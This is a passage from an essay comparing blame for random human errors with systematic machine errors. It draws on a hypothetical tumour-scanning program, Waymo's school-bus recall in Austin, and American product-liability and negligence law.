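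The larger change comes when the hospital can identify patients with the inherited condition in advance. A doctor who knows about the blind spot and still sends one of them home because of the machine's reading accepts an even chance that any tumour has been missed. This resembles the trapped worker's case, and the special stringency principle applies. The hospital can also no longer excuse its use of the machine by saying it is as good as human readers, because human readers would miss about 2 of the 200 tumours in this group and the machine would miss 100. If people read this group's scans and the machine reads the rest, total misses fall from 100 to about 2.

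The developer may have discovered the link with the inherited condition but have no list of patients, while the hospital has the list but has never heard of the link. Neither then has individualized knowledge, although together they could work out who is in danger. Most of the blame would fall on the developer for keeping quiet.

When risk is calculated only from known facts, ignorance makes it look smaller. The developer who skipped the test knows of no blind spot, so the calculated risk for each patient stays at 1 in 100. This is less of a problem for Johnson, who offers the method as a way to decide whether conduct was justified and lawful, and leaves culpability as a further question. The developer also knows that the test never took place and, like anyone in the business, that medical programs with good average scores can do badly on particular groups, so the calculation should include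 both facts.

### Defiance and conduct with no excuse

Simons allows exceptions to the rule against adding things up, including one for defiant repetition. Someone who causes harm, hears about it, and goes on doing the same thing may show a contempt for the victims that no single act would have revealed. A developer who sells one flawed version of the tumour program might be merely careless. If doctors then report the blind spot and the developer sells five more versions with the same flaw, an observer who looks at each sale separately will miss any contempt shown by the repetition.

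The other exception is for extremely unjustifiable conduct. A person who poisons one packet of painkillers on a supermarket shelf doesn't know who will buy it, and the risk to each shopper may be tiny. Nobody would treat the poisoner more leniently than someone who had picked a victim, because nothing justifies the act.

Ordinary use of the tumour program is far from this exception, since the program finds 9,900 tumours that need treatment. The exception might cover a developer who hid the blind spot from hospitals to save a trivial sum, but that developer is so culpable because of the reason for taking the risk. A hospital director who hid the readers' drunkenness for the same reason would be just as bad, even though drunken readers' errors are about as random as errors can be.

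### The hospital knows too

People who argue for blaming the developer compare the developer, who plans thousands of readings, with a human reader who does one reading badly. The developer is more like the director of a hospital that employs human readers, because the director also knows roughly how many tumours the readers will miss. If this statistical knowledge makes the developer a knowing wrongdoer, then the director is one too.

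A director who schedules twelve-hour shifts can hardly point to a reader's tiredness as an independent cause of a missed tumour. One objection is that the reader is a responsible adult, so the failure is the reader's and not the director's. This would have some force if the reader had chosen to miss the tumour, because people do sometimes escape blame for harm that someone else freely decides to cause. But the reader missed it by mistake.

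A better reason for treating the two differently is that developers have more control over testing. A developer can run a program overnight on every old scan it can obtain and look for kinds of tumour that the program misses. A director can audit the readers, but their performance varies from day to day, and they may take more care when they know that someone is checking. Developers will therefore often have had a better opportunity to find out what was wrong, and will have less excuse for not knowing. But some developers do search thoroughly, and this is no reason to blame them more than an equally thorough director.

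When institutions are compared in this way, both arrangements have managers who knew the statistics. The human arrangement also has another possible target of blame, the people who read the scans, since they might have been at fault when they did so.

### Whether a slip deserves blame

The argument is appealing largely because the reader who slips seems to have done little or nothing wrong. To illustrate how ignorance can excuse, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John, who presses a button he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and hurts herself. John doesn't seem to be to blame, unless he was to blame for not knowing what the button did. A reader who doesn't notice that they have left a corner of the scan unexamined is in the same position.

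Philosophers usually assume that blame requires a moral defect in the person, such as ill will or indifference, and the absence of an excuse. Santiago Amaya and John Doris disagree. They argue that people sometimes break moral rules through *performance mistakes*, in which someone with decent values and adequate skill fails to do what they meant to do. It often seems reasonable to hold these people responsible, even though the mistake reflects no flaw in their character. A father who forgets to collect his daughter from school may love her as much as any other parent does, but she can still reasonably be angry with him.

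That does not show how much blame a slip deserves. The daughter's anger may be a demand for an apology and more care next time, and a father can owe both without having been a bad father, even briefly. Tiredness and distraction also seem to reduce blame much more for slips than for deliberate acts.

On either view, it doesn't follow that the developer is more to blame than the reader. A developer who took every reasonable precaution deserves no blame, while a reader who slips deserves either none or some, depending on whether slips are blameworthy. The developer is more to blame only if they did something wrong, such as skipping a test or hiding a result.

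### Tracing the slip to an earlier choice

Another way to blame someone for a slip is to look for an earlier choice that led to it. Holly Smith's classic *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) separates the *benighting act*, by which people leave themselves ignorant, from the *unwitting act* that the ignorance later produces. In one of her cases, a secretary reads a spy novel when she should be surveying her colleagues' blood types for a school project by her boss's daughter. A colleague is then badly injured and dies because nobody knows his blood type. The secretary neglected her work, but it would be unfair to blame her for a death that nobody could have expected to result.

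In *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance*, the philosopher Daniel Miller contrasts her with Dr Adams, who gives a patient a medicine to which the patient is fatally allergic. A nurse had offered Adams the patient's medical records beforehand, and Adams chose not to look, knowing that such records often contain allergy warnings. Adams didn't know that the medicine would kill the patient, but is to blame for the death because it resulted from a choice Adams knew was dangerous. Miller calls this blame *derivative*. Blame is *direct* when it depends only on the control and awareness a person had at the time of the act.

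Adams foresaw the kind of harm that comes from ignoring records, but not this particular death. Miller thinks foresight of the kind of harm is the right requirement for blame. In a well-known case from this literature, Jeff decides as a teenager to become a jerk and, decades later, is cruel to employees he is dismissing. As a teenager, he could have foreseen that a jerk would treat people badly, though not that he would dismiss these employees.

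Suppose a radiologist stays up until three in the morning before a day's work to finish a television series, knowing that tired radiologists miss 3 tumours in 100 and rested ones miss 1. The radiologist can expect about two extra misses in the next 100 tumours, but can't say which patients will suffer. If the radiologist then overlooks a tumour through tiredness, the miss results from a choice made with the same kind of statistical knowledge that the developer of a diagnostic program has. Since both knew the risk, the remaining difference is how good their reasons were for taking it. A developer who releases a program that works as well as rested radiologists has a much better reason than the radiologist had for staying up.

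Miller argues that derivative blame requires foreseen harm, not merely foreseeable harm, at least for anyone who also believes that blameless ignorance excuses. Miller claims that a person can do everything they should to inform themselves and still overlook something they could have foreseen. Such a person is blamelessly ignorant. If blameless ignorance excuses, they aren't to blame for what follows, but they may be if blame requires only that the harm was foreseeable.

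A developer could easily be in this position. Suppose a programmer knows that the training set contains few scans of the rare type, and that programs tend to do badly on cases that were rare in their training data. The programmer carries out every test that the profession asks for but never connects the two facts. The blind spot was foreseeable because the programmer knew both. On Miller's view, whether the programmer is to blame depends on whether the failure to connect them was itself blameworthy. If it was only a lapse of attention, then the developer, whose knowledge was supposed to contrast with the reader's slip, has also made a slip.

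Smith saw a further difficulty for tracing. If blame requires a bad motive behind the act itself, someone who acts unwittingly may be to blame only for the earlier choice, not for the harm. The tired reader would be equally to blame for staying up late whether or not a patient suffered.

### Lucky and unlucky carelessness

In *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss* (1995), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who are each distracted for a moment on the same road. Fate hits a motorcyclist and owes him millions in compensation, while Fortune hits nobody. They were equally careless and differed only in luck, so Waldron asks how the law can justify treating them so differently.

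Philosophers speak of *moral luck* when a difference in outcome seems to change how much blame people deserve, and not just what they owe. Those who reject moral luck can appeal to cases such as Russian roulette. In the version Maheshwari discusses, Bill points a revolver at a sleeping man for fun and pulls the trigger, with one chance in six of killing him. The gun doesn't fire, but most people think Bill has still done wrong. Tom Parr and Adam Slavny, whom Maheshwari quotes, write that people who impose risks commit wrongs "when they cast the dice", whatever the result. Maheshwari's own account ties the wrong of risking a death to the wrong of killing, which would explain why risking someone's life is worse than risking their hat.

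Luck affects readers much more than it affects developers. Suppose 200 readers share the 10,000 scans equally, so that each reads 50. If each reader misses 1 tumour in 100 at random, the chance that a given reader misses none is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61 per cent. About 121 readers will have no misses to be blamed for, and the other 79 or so will share the 100 misses. The developer is virtually certain to harm somebody, because good and bad luck even out over 10,000 scans.

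Developers may seem more blameworthy partly because most readers look innocent through luck, while the developer always has victims. That feeling is a mistake if luck shouldn't affect blame, since a scan carried the same risk whether a person or the machine read it. If luck should affect blame, the developer is more to blame than any one reader, because it produced all 100 misses. But it also produced 9,900 correct readings, while each reader produced about 50.

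### Programmed choices and split-second reactions

Patrick Lin, a philosopher of technology, made a similar argument about self-driving cars in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2015). He argued that people may forgive a driver who makes a bad split-second decision, such as swerving into oncoming traffic instead of an empty field. A car's programmers have time to get the decision right, so they bear more responsibility if it turns out badly.

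Lin is right that having time to deliberate removes an excuse. A frightened driver can't consult colleagues or test alternatives in a simulator, so it would be unreasonable to judge the driver as though they could. A programmer who hadn't considered what the car should do when a child runs into the road could not plead panic. In this sense, people should judge the programmed choice more strictly.

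A stricter standard increases blame only for those who fail to meet it. Suppose the programmers study thousands of crashes and find that cars do the least harm overall if they brake hard and stay in their lane. A car then follows this rule and kills someone whom a swerve would have saved. The programmers knew that such a death would happen eventually, but they had a good reason for the rule and couldn't have known who would die, so they are like the careful tunnel builder. Their decision is unlike premeditated murder. Premeditation makes a killing worse because the killer has had time to reconsider and still wants the victim dead, whereas these programmers used the time to reduce the number of deaths.

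A worse rule would steer the car towards cyclists when a crash is unavoidable, because bicycles do less damage to the car. This would put the risk on a recognisable group for a bad reason. Simons's special stringency principle may apply here, depending on how large a risk each cyclist would bear, and the programmers would be more culpable because they had time to think.

Lin's argument is about choices, and many machine errors are not choices. Nobody instructed the tumour program to overlook the rare type. It may have learned from too few examples, and if the developer had no reasonable way of knowing this, nobody made a decision about those patients that could be judged strictly. Choosing the program's sensitivity setting is more clearly a decision. Suppose one setting misses 100 tumours and recalls 5,000 healthy people for further tests, while another misses 80 and recalls 12,000. Someone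 has to decide whether finding 20 more tumours is worth recalling 7,000 more healthy people, and has time to think it over.

Hospitals that use human readers make the same sort of decision when they tell readers how suspicious a shadow must look before they recall a patient. They also decide how many scans each reader must get through in an hour. Drivers, too, make some of their choices well before an emergency, such as setting off tired or leaving a phone switched on beside them. A driver who then reacts too late may deserve sympathy for the half-second before the crash, but had plenty of time to think about those earlier choices.

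## Repeating a known error and correcting it

Developers and hospital directors both know in advance that some errors will happen, but systematic errors are easier to correct, which is a reason to prefer them. A developer who finds the tumour program's blind spot can send a corrected version to every hospital overnight, whereas a director who finds that the readers are careless has to retrain them one at a time and start again with each new recruit.

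The program's advantage could be large over several years. Suppose the program and the readers each miss 100 tumours in the first year, and the developer then repairs the blind spot. If retraining cuts the readers' misses by a tenth each year, they will have missed about 410 tumours after five years, while the program's total will still be 100.

That calculation assumes that somebody will notice the errors and find their cause, and that the repair will work without creating a new fault. Patients also remain at risk in the meantime unless the hospital stops using the program. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, tested these assumptions after its cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia.

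### The fault and the November update

American drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop arm, a sign on its side that warns of children getting on or off. Waymo's cars sometimes drove on, and the company explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

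Waymo designed its software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. By Waymo's account, this feature caused no problems with school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing.

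Waymo's cars passed school buses because of a sensible feature and a change made elsewhere in the software, not because anyone at the company decided they should. Waymo did not say in the filing how it had tested the release around school buses, so it is hard to judge whether reasonable testing would have exposed the problem.

Waymo later traced the first known event to 22 September, when a car with the fault slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. In October engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a correction ahead of the next routine update, and Waymo installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Installation took only 12 days of the eight weeks between the first known event and the last correction. Waymo owned every car, so it didn't have to wait for customers to bring them in.

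The recall that Waymo filed on 10 December was the formal report of the November update, which every affected car already had. Waymo reported that the fault had caused no collisions and that it knew of 12 related traffic citations, all for events between 25 September and 14 November.

A company can correct a whole fleet at once, while no school district could retrain 3,000 drivers in 12 days. But the company can also make the whole fleet worse at once. The August release had roughly the effect of making 3,000 drivers worse in a month, which no driving instructor could do. The argument for systematic errors therefore depends on the company making more good changes than bad ones.

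### What happened after the update

Austin's school district has cameras on its buses that record passing vehicles. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, reports 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district about its software. In one of them, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

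The district concluded that the update was not working, but those five violations don't establish this. The latest of the 19 happened on 14 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo was still installing the update until the 17th, so the cars involved may have been running the old software.

The same explanation can't account for later violations. On 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief complained in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. That month the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Waymo cars committed further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD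 parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

By 10 February the Austin district's total had reached 25, so six violations came after the completed update. That is about one every two weeks, including school holidays, down from the 1.5 a week the district had counted in the autumn.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished the update, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The period after the update was much longer than the period before it, so most incidents could have come after the update even if it made them less frequent. If there had been 10 incidents in the nine weeks before 17 November 2025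 and 20 in the following fifty weeks, two-thirds would have come after the update, even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half.

The real numbers would settle this, but *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that NHTSA treats the total as confidential. The regulator must have counted different incidents from the district's 25, only six of which came after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car that passes a bus gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it.

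Waymo has had trouble with other repairs. It recalled its software in June 2026 because of how cars behaved around freeway construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Austin police had complained a year before the November recall that Waymo cars disregarded officers' directions, and Waymo had answered that it was making progress. Even if a company can install a repair in days, it may take a year to find one that works.

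### One kind of event, several causes

The violation on 12 January had little to do with the fault in the August release. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

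This appears to have been a human error within an automated system. Correcting how the software yields to buses would not have prevented it. The error may still have had a systematic cause, such as a screen that made flashing lights hard for the worker to see. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The violations before the update may have had several causes too. Waymo linked 12 citations across all its cities to the fault, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven of those either had another cause or had not yet been connected with this one. The fault involved cars that had stopped, or were stopping, and then moved off, but NewsNation reported that in some of the district's videos the cars did not stop for the bus at all, or passed one stop arm and halted abruptly beside the bus. In the Atlanta incident that prompted NHTSA's original investigation,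 Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there.

"Passing a stopped school bus" therefore describes a kind of event that can have several causes, and one repair removes only the events that share a cause. Similarly, if the tumour program missed some rare tumours because it had learned from too few examples, and others because of a setting on one make of scanner, adding examples would not fix the scanner problem. One repair will remove the errors everywhere only if they all have the same cause and it has been correctly identified.

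The distinction also affects blame. If the December violations came from the August fault, Waymo had declared a known error repaired when it wasn't. If they came from something else, Waymo may not have known about that fault. This excuse has limits, because a company can describe almost any failure in enough detail to make it count as new. By early December Waymo knew that its cars were still passing school buses. That was enough to call for a precaution that would work whatever the cause, such as keeping the cars away from school buses until engineers understood the problem.

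### Waymo and Austin's other drivers

Human drivers illegally pass Austin's school buses far more often than Waymo's cars do. The usual figure is about 7,000 times a year, but officials have applied it to different periods. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, gave the current number as a little over 7,000 a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district adopted its present camera system. Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, told FOX 7 in January that his force had issued more than 7,000 citations since August. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, by the technology speaker Jim Harris, puts the count at 8,000 between mid-August and 10 February. The total for a full school year is probably well above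 7,000.

Harris's figures cover the same months for both groups, so they are the better ones to compare.

| Basis of comparison | Waymo | Other vehicles | Waymo compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total violations | 25 | 8,000 | 1/320 as many |
| Per vehicle | 1 for every 4 | 1 for every 263 | About 65 times as many |
| Per million miles (rough estimate) | 10 | 0.6 | About 16 times as many |
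| Per stopped bus encountered | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Harris compared violations per vehicle, using counts of just over 100 Waymo cars and 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin. This method puts Waymo at a disadvantage because a taxi is on the road for much of the day, while most private cars are parked.

A comparison per mile corrects for this, but it requires Waymo's mileage in Austin, which neither the district nor NHTSA gives. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) estimates that about 2,000 Waymo vehicles nationwide drove a total of about two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles each. The estimate in the table assumes that Waymo's cars in Austin matched that average and that an ordinary car covers 250 miles a week. Waymo's rate then falls from 65 times that of other vehicles to about 16 times. If the two million miles were spread over the 3,067 vehicles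 in the recall, Waymo's rate would be about 25 times as high.

Even miles are a poor measure, because they don't show how often a car meets a stopped school bus. Greater Austin extends well beyond the school district, and many of its 2.1 million vehicles may seldom come across one of the district's buses, while Waymo's cars work in the city all day. If Waymo's cars met 5,000 stopped buses in those months, they passed 1 in 200. Other drivers did worse than Waymo if they met a million stopped buses, passing 1 in 125, but better if they met four million, passing 1 in 500.

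These encounter numbers are invented, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) directs Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. A fair comparison also needs the number of encounters that human drivers had on the same streets at the same hours. The incident on 12 January shows why the streets matter, because one Waymo and five vehicles driven by people passed the bus on that five-lane road.

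The district also contrasts Waymo with drivers who learn. "The Waymos were not learning," Pickford told the Texas Tribune. Harris says 1 per cent of people who receive a ticket receive another. Pickford says about 98 per cent of those ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket, which makes the repeat rate about 2 per cent.

A low repeat rate is weak evidence of learning, however, because few drivers get a ticket in the first place. On Harris's figures, about 0.4 per cent of greater Austin's vehicles passed a bus illegally in those months. If tickets had no effect and violations were spread among drivers by chance, about 0.4 per cent of ticketed drivers would have got another in a period of the same length. The actual repeat rate was around five times that. People who get tickets probably meet more buses, or care less about them, than the average driver, so the fines may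 still have changed their behaviour, even though the repeat rate can't show it.

Human violations don't look much like random slips either. Harris cites an NHTSA study of why drivers illegally pass school buses, in which over 30 per cent didn't care, 25 per cent were in a hurry, 24 per cent said they didn't know the law, and only 12 per cent were distracted. If Austin's drivers are similar, many of them deserve more blame for a violation than anyone at Waymo did for the company's first few.

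### One driver or a hundred

How bad Waymo's record looks depends on what counts as one driver. If all the cars running the same software are one driver, that driver received 25 tickets in six months, and a person with that record would probably no longer be allowed to drive. If each car is a separate driver, at least three-quarters of the hundred or so in Austin had no tickets, and most of the rest may have had only one.

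Treating the fleet as one driver fits how the errors arise, because a ticket for one car is evidence about how all the others drive, whereas a person's ticket is almost no evidence about how the neighbours drive. But a fleet drives far more than any one person. On the same rough assumptions about mileage, Austin's Waymo cars covered 2.5 million miles in 25 weeks, which would take an ordinary driver about 190 years. One violation roughly every eight years is a poor record compared with the local average, but few people would consider that driver dangerous.

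Treating the cars as a hundred drivers accounts for mileage better, because each car is judged on roughly what it did, but it ignores earlier warnings to the company. A person who gets a first ticket may not have realised that the law required a stop. When the fifteenth Waymo car got its first ticket, the company that controlled it already knew about fourteen others.

Neither picture is quite right for blame, because Waymo's staff, not the cars, receive the warnings and decide what to do about them. Before the staff knew of the fault, the August release was one mistake with many results. Each further violation exposed more children to danger but was not another act of carelessness, just as a developer who skips one test has been careless once, even if the program misses 100 tumours. Once the staff knew, they made a new decision each time they reviewed the evidence and kept the cars running,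 and each decision can be good or bad.

It therefore matters when Waymo found out. Pickford argued that Waymo knew about the violations because it paid every ticket on time, but NewsNation reported that the district wrote on 29 October to ask for $2,100 in outstanding fines. The office that pays fines may also never speak to the engineers. But Waymo's engineers found the fault that month, and its safety committee acted on it on 30 October, so from then on the company can't claim it didn't know.

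### When carrying on becomes a choice

In its letter of 20 November, the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed the company to ask whether it had paused or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused the district's demand. Pickford told FOX 7 Austin, in *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, that the company "disagreed with our risk assessment". Waymo told NewsNation that the updates had meaningfully improved performance and that its cars had proceeded cautiously, with nobody in their path.

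In late November that was reasonable to believe. Waymo had found a cause, corrected it and finished installing the correction only three days before the letter. The violation on 1 December should have made it less confident. Waymo now knew that an updated car had passed a bus, and it could have prevented further violations at school times, whatever their cause, by not running the cars then. From that point, running them at those times was a choice to accept a known risk.

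A choice to accept a risk can still be justified. The city lets people drive at school times, knowing that they will illegally pass thousands of buses, and the district asks ticketed drivers to pay $300, not to stay off the road for eight hours a day. One reason to ask more of Waymo is that it can stop all its cars with one decision, while nobody can stop all of Austin's other drivers that way. Waymo's conduct also does not amount to the defiant repetition that Simons thought revealed contempt for victims. The company corrected the software before regulators asked about a correction, tested its cars with the district's buses and filed a recall. Michigan Public (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as acknowledging that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better."

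Waymo's main defence is its overall record. It told FOX 7 that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians than human drivers do. If Waymo paused, some of its passengers would travel with human drivers, who also pass school buses and, if Waymo's figure holds in Austin at school times, hit more pedestrians. A pause might then leave children near buses no safer and put other pedestrians in more danger.

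The risk from each violation also appears to be small. NHTSA counted 36 children killed by other vehicles near school buses in the ten years to 2023. Harris cites an estimate of 43.5 million illegal passes a year, extrapolated from what bus drivers in 36 states and Washington, DC, saw on one day. That is roughly one death for every 12 million passes. The estimate is crude and ignores injuries, and a pass with a child in the road is far more dangerous than most. Still, it helps explain how Waymo and the district could judge the risk of the same six violations differently.

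A good overall record can therefore justify keeping Waymo's cars on the road, provided that the record holds for the hours in question and that the likely replacement is no safer around buses. But it can't excuse leaving out a less drastic precaution, just as having fewer deaths than most sites can't excuse a tunnel builder who leaves out a worthwhile one. Waymo might have routed cars away from bus stops at school times, or made any car that had stopped for a school bus wait until the bus moved off. If such measures were practical, Waymo needed a reason other than its accident rate for not using them.

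Waymo has imposed partial restrictions for other faults. When its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a repair, according to the recall summary *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026). When its cars had trouble around freeway construction zones, it restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, it told NHTSA (2026). It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, nine days after it started installing the repair.

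These cases are not exactly parallel. A taxi that avoids freeways can still take passengers most places, while the district's demand would have shut down the Austin service for eight hours of every school day. A car in floodwater may also be more dangerous than a car creeping past a bus. A difference less flattering to Waymo is that the flooded road threatened its own passengers, while the school-bus violations threatened children who had never agreed to ride.

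The defence from accident rates depends on a comparison that Waymo could make. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board reviewed information about how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company later maintained that it performed better around buses than human drivers did. It did not include the rates in the recall filing, so the district had to rely on the company's claim.

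## How the law treats design defects, one-off defects and careless people

If a Waymo car had injured a child while passing a stopped school bus, the family could have sued the company over the design of its software, whereas with a human driver they would have needed to show that the driver was careless. American courts also distinguish a defect in one unit of a product from a defect in the design shared by every unit, which is close to the difference between random and systematic errors. They are often stricter about the defect in a single unit.

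### A bad unit and a bad plan

Many American judges take their definitions of product defects from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of product-liability law by a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Its rules bind nobody until a state adopts them. Section 2 divides defects into three kinds. If the pin that holds up a hospital bed's side rail leaves the factory cracked, that bed has a *manufacturing defect*, because it departs from the company's design. If the design itself calls for a pin too thin to hold a heavy patient, every bed has a *design defect*. If the pin is strong enough for most patients but the company never tells nurses the weight limit, the beds have a *warning defect*.

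A patient injured by the cracked pin does not have to show that anyone at the factory was careless, because under section 2 the bed is defective "even though all possible care was exercised" in making it. A patient injured by the thin pin generally has to show that the risk was foreseeable, that a reasonable alternative design, such as a thicker pin, would have reduced the risk, and that the bed was not reasonably safe without it. A patient who claims that the warnings were inadequate generally has to show the same things, with a reasonable warning in place of the alternative design.

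Suppose cracked pins injure ten patients a year and thin pins injure ten others just as badly. The company must pay the patients injured by cracked pins, but it may owe the others nothing if a thicker pin would have made the rail jam in an emergency. In that case, courts are harder on a fault in some beds than on a fault in every bed, which is the opposite of how people commonly feel about machines.

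The classic argument for liability without carelessness comes from Justice Roger Traynor's opinion in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* lists Traynor's reasons as deterrence, reliance, insurance and administrative costs. The company can improve its inspections, which the waitress has to rely on. The company can also add a fraction of a cent to the price of every drink and use the money to pay the few people its bottles injure. And nobody has to reconstruct what happened on the bottling line.

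Most of this applies equally to a thin pin. However, anyone can see that a cracked pin is wrong by comparing it with the company's own drawing, and that comparison does not work for a thin pin, which matches the drawing. The injury itself cannot be the test either. Carmakers would then owe money for almost every crash, because every car would hurt fewer people if it could not exceed 20 mph. Judges therefore compare the design with one that the company could reasonably have chosen.

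These legal categories match patterns of error only loosely. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, random or not. A bad delivery of steel could put cracks in 5,000 pins, all of which break under the same load. A design can also produce random errors. If a scanning program worked exactly as its developer intended and still missed 1 tumour in 100 at random, a patient would have to challenge the design. Some states demand less of plaintiffs who bring such a challenge. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, an open textbook, notes that the Restatement's apparent requirement of an alternative design is controversial, and the Florida Supreme Court rejected it in 2015.

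### Two tests for a design

Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on a construction site when its load shifted. He jumped off, and falling timber injured him. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California overturned a verdict for the manufacturer and set out two ways to show that a design is defective. According to Casebriefs' summary, a design fails the *consumer-expectations test* if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or foreseeable use. It fails the *risk-utility test* if its benefits don't outweigh its dangers.

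A plaintiff needs to win on only one of these tests. The California judges also made the manufacturer prove that its design was worth the risk, once the plaintiff had shown that the design caused the injury. Most states require the plaintiff to prove that the design was not worth the risk.

The consumer-expectations test is closer to ordinary feelings about machines. Jurors could find a driverless car defective because people expect any car to stop for a school bus, even if the fleet's record is excellent. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, this test governed the broad strict liability of the previous Restatement, issued in 1965. The test works poorly when people have no definite expectations. Few patients could say how often to expect a scanning program to miss a rare tumour. In 1994 the California court limited the test to cases that jurors can judge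 from everyday experience.

The risk-utility test requires numbers, even if they are only estimates. Suppose the tumour program misses 100 rare tumours a year, and each miss causes $300,000 of harm, counting treatment, lost earnings and whatever value jurors put on suffering and early death. The developer could have chosen one of three other designs.

| Alternative design | Extra cost per year | Misses prevented | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
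|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the program on more scans of the rare type | $3m | 60 | $18m | $15m |
| Add a second program built in a different way | $14m | 90 | $27m | $13m |
| Have a person reread every scan | $40m | 99 | $29.7m | −$10.3m |

The design is defective if the developer chose none of these, because extra training would have cost $3 million and prevented $18 million of harm. Rereading every scan costs more than the harm it prevents, so nobody could fault the developer for leaving it out. The second program is harder to classify because it is worthwhile compared with the original design, but compared with the extra training it costs $11 million more and prevents only 30 more misses, worth $9 million. A developer who had chosen the extra training could therefore defend stopping there. Forty patients a year would still go undiagnosed because of a weakness the developer knew about,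 and none of them would have a good design-defect claim.

A design change that prevents one kind of injury can also put other people's lives at risk. Mark Grady's *The American Negligence Rule* (2019) describes a 1940 case in which a power line broke in a storm and fell on a telephone wire, making a loud noise that injured a woman on the phone. She argued that the companies should have hung mesh baskets under the power lines. The New Hampshire Supreme Court disagreed, because the baskets would have kept broken lines live and put people in the street at greater risk of electrocution.

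### Careless people and their employers

If a human reader overlooks a patient's tumour, the patient has to sue for *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. What counts as reasonable often depends on the same weighing of costs and harms. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand wrote that liability depends on whether B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss. Suppose keeping a man aboard for a day costs $50 and would eliminate a 1 in 1,000 chance of $100,000 in damage. PL is then $100, which is more than $50, so the owner should keep him aboard.

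The formula works well for what Grady calls *durable* precautions, such as a fire escape, which an owner installs once, but badly for *nondurable* ones, which people have to keep renewing, such as counting sponges during an operation or looking out for pedestrians. Nobody manages to take a nondurable precaution every time. Grady (1994), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, cites an estimate that drivers make one error every two miles and have one collision every 61,000 miles, or about 30,000 errors for each collision. Grady compares these lapses to unforced errors in tennis, which even champions don't try to eliminate, because playing that cautiously would lose them matches.

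Grady calls these omissions *compliance errors*, and argued in 1994 that courts usually hold people liable for them anyway. In one case, a roller coaster employee had to brake each car before a curve. The employee once failed to do so, for no known reason, and the car left the track. The court held that the failure was negligence in itself. Grady's explanation is that a careful driver's rare lapse looks just like a careless driver's frequent one, and a court could tell them apart only by investigating how each person usually drives. Courts avoid this by holding both drivers liable, which creates what Grady calls a pocket of strict liability inside the law of negligence.

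In the 2019 article, Grady gave more weight to juries' leniency. A lawyer who forgot to file a client's claim before the deadline admitted having "screwed up", but the jury still found for the lawyer. Judges who decide cases without a jury are less forgiving. If a surgeon at a federal hospital leaves a sponge in a patient and it causes harm, a judge will normally rule for the patient as a matter of law, but a surgeon at a private hospital may persuade a jury to overlook the same mistake.

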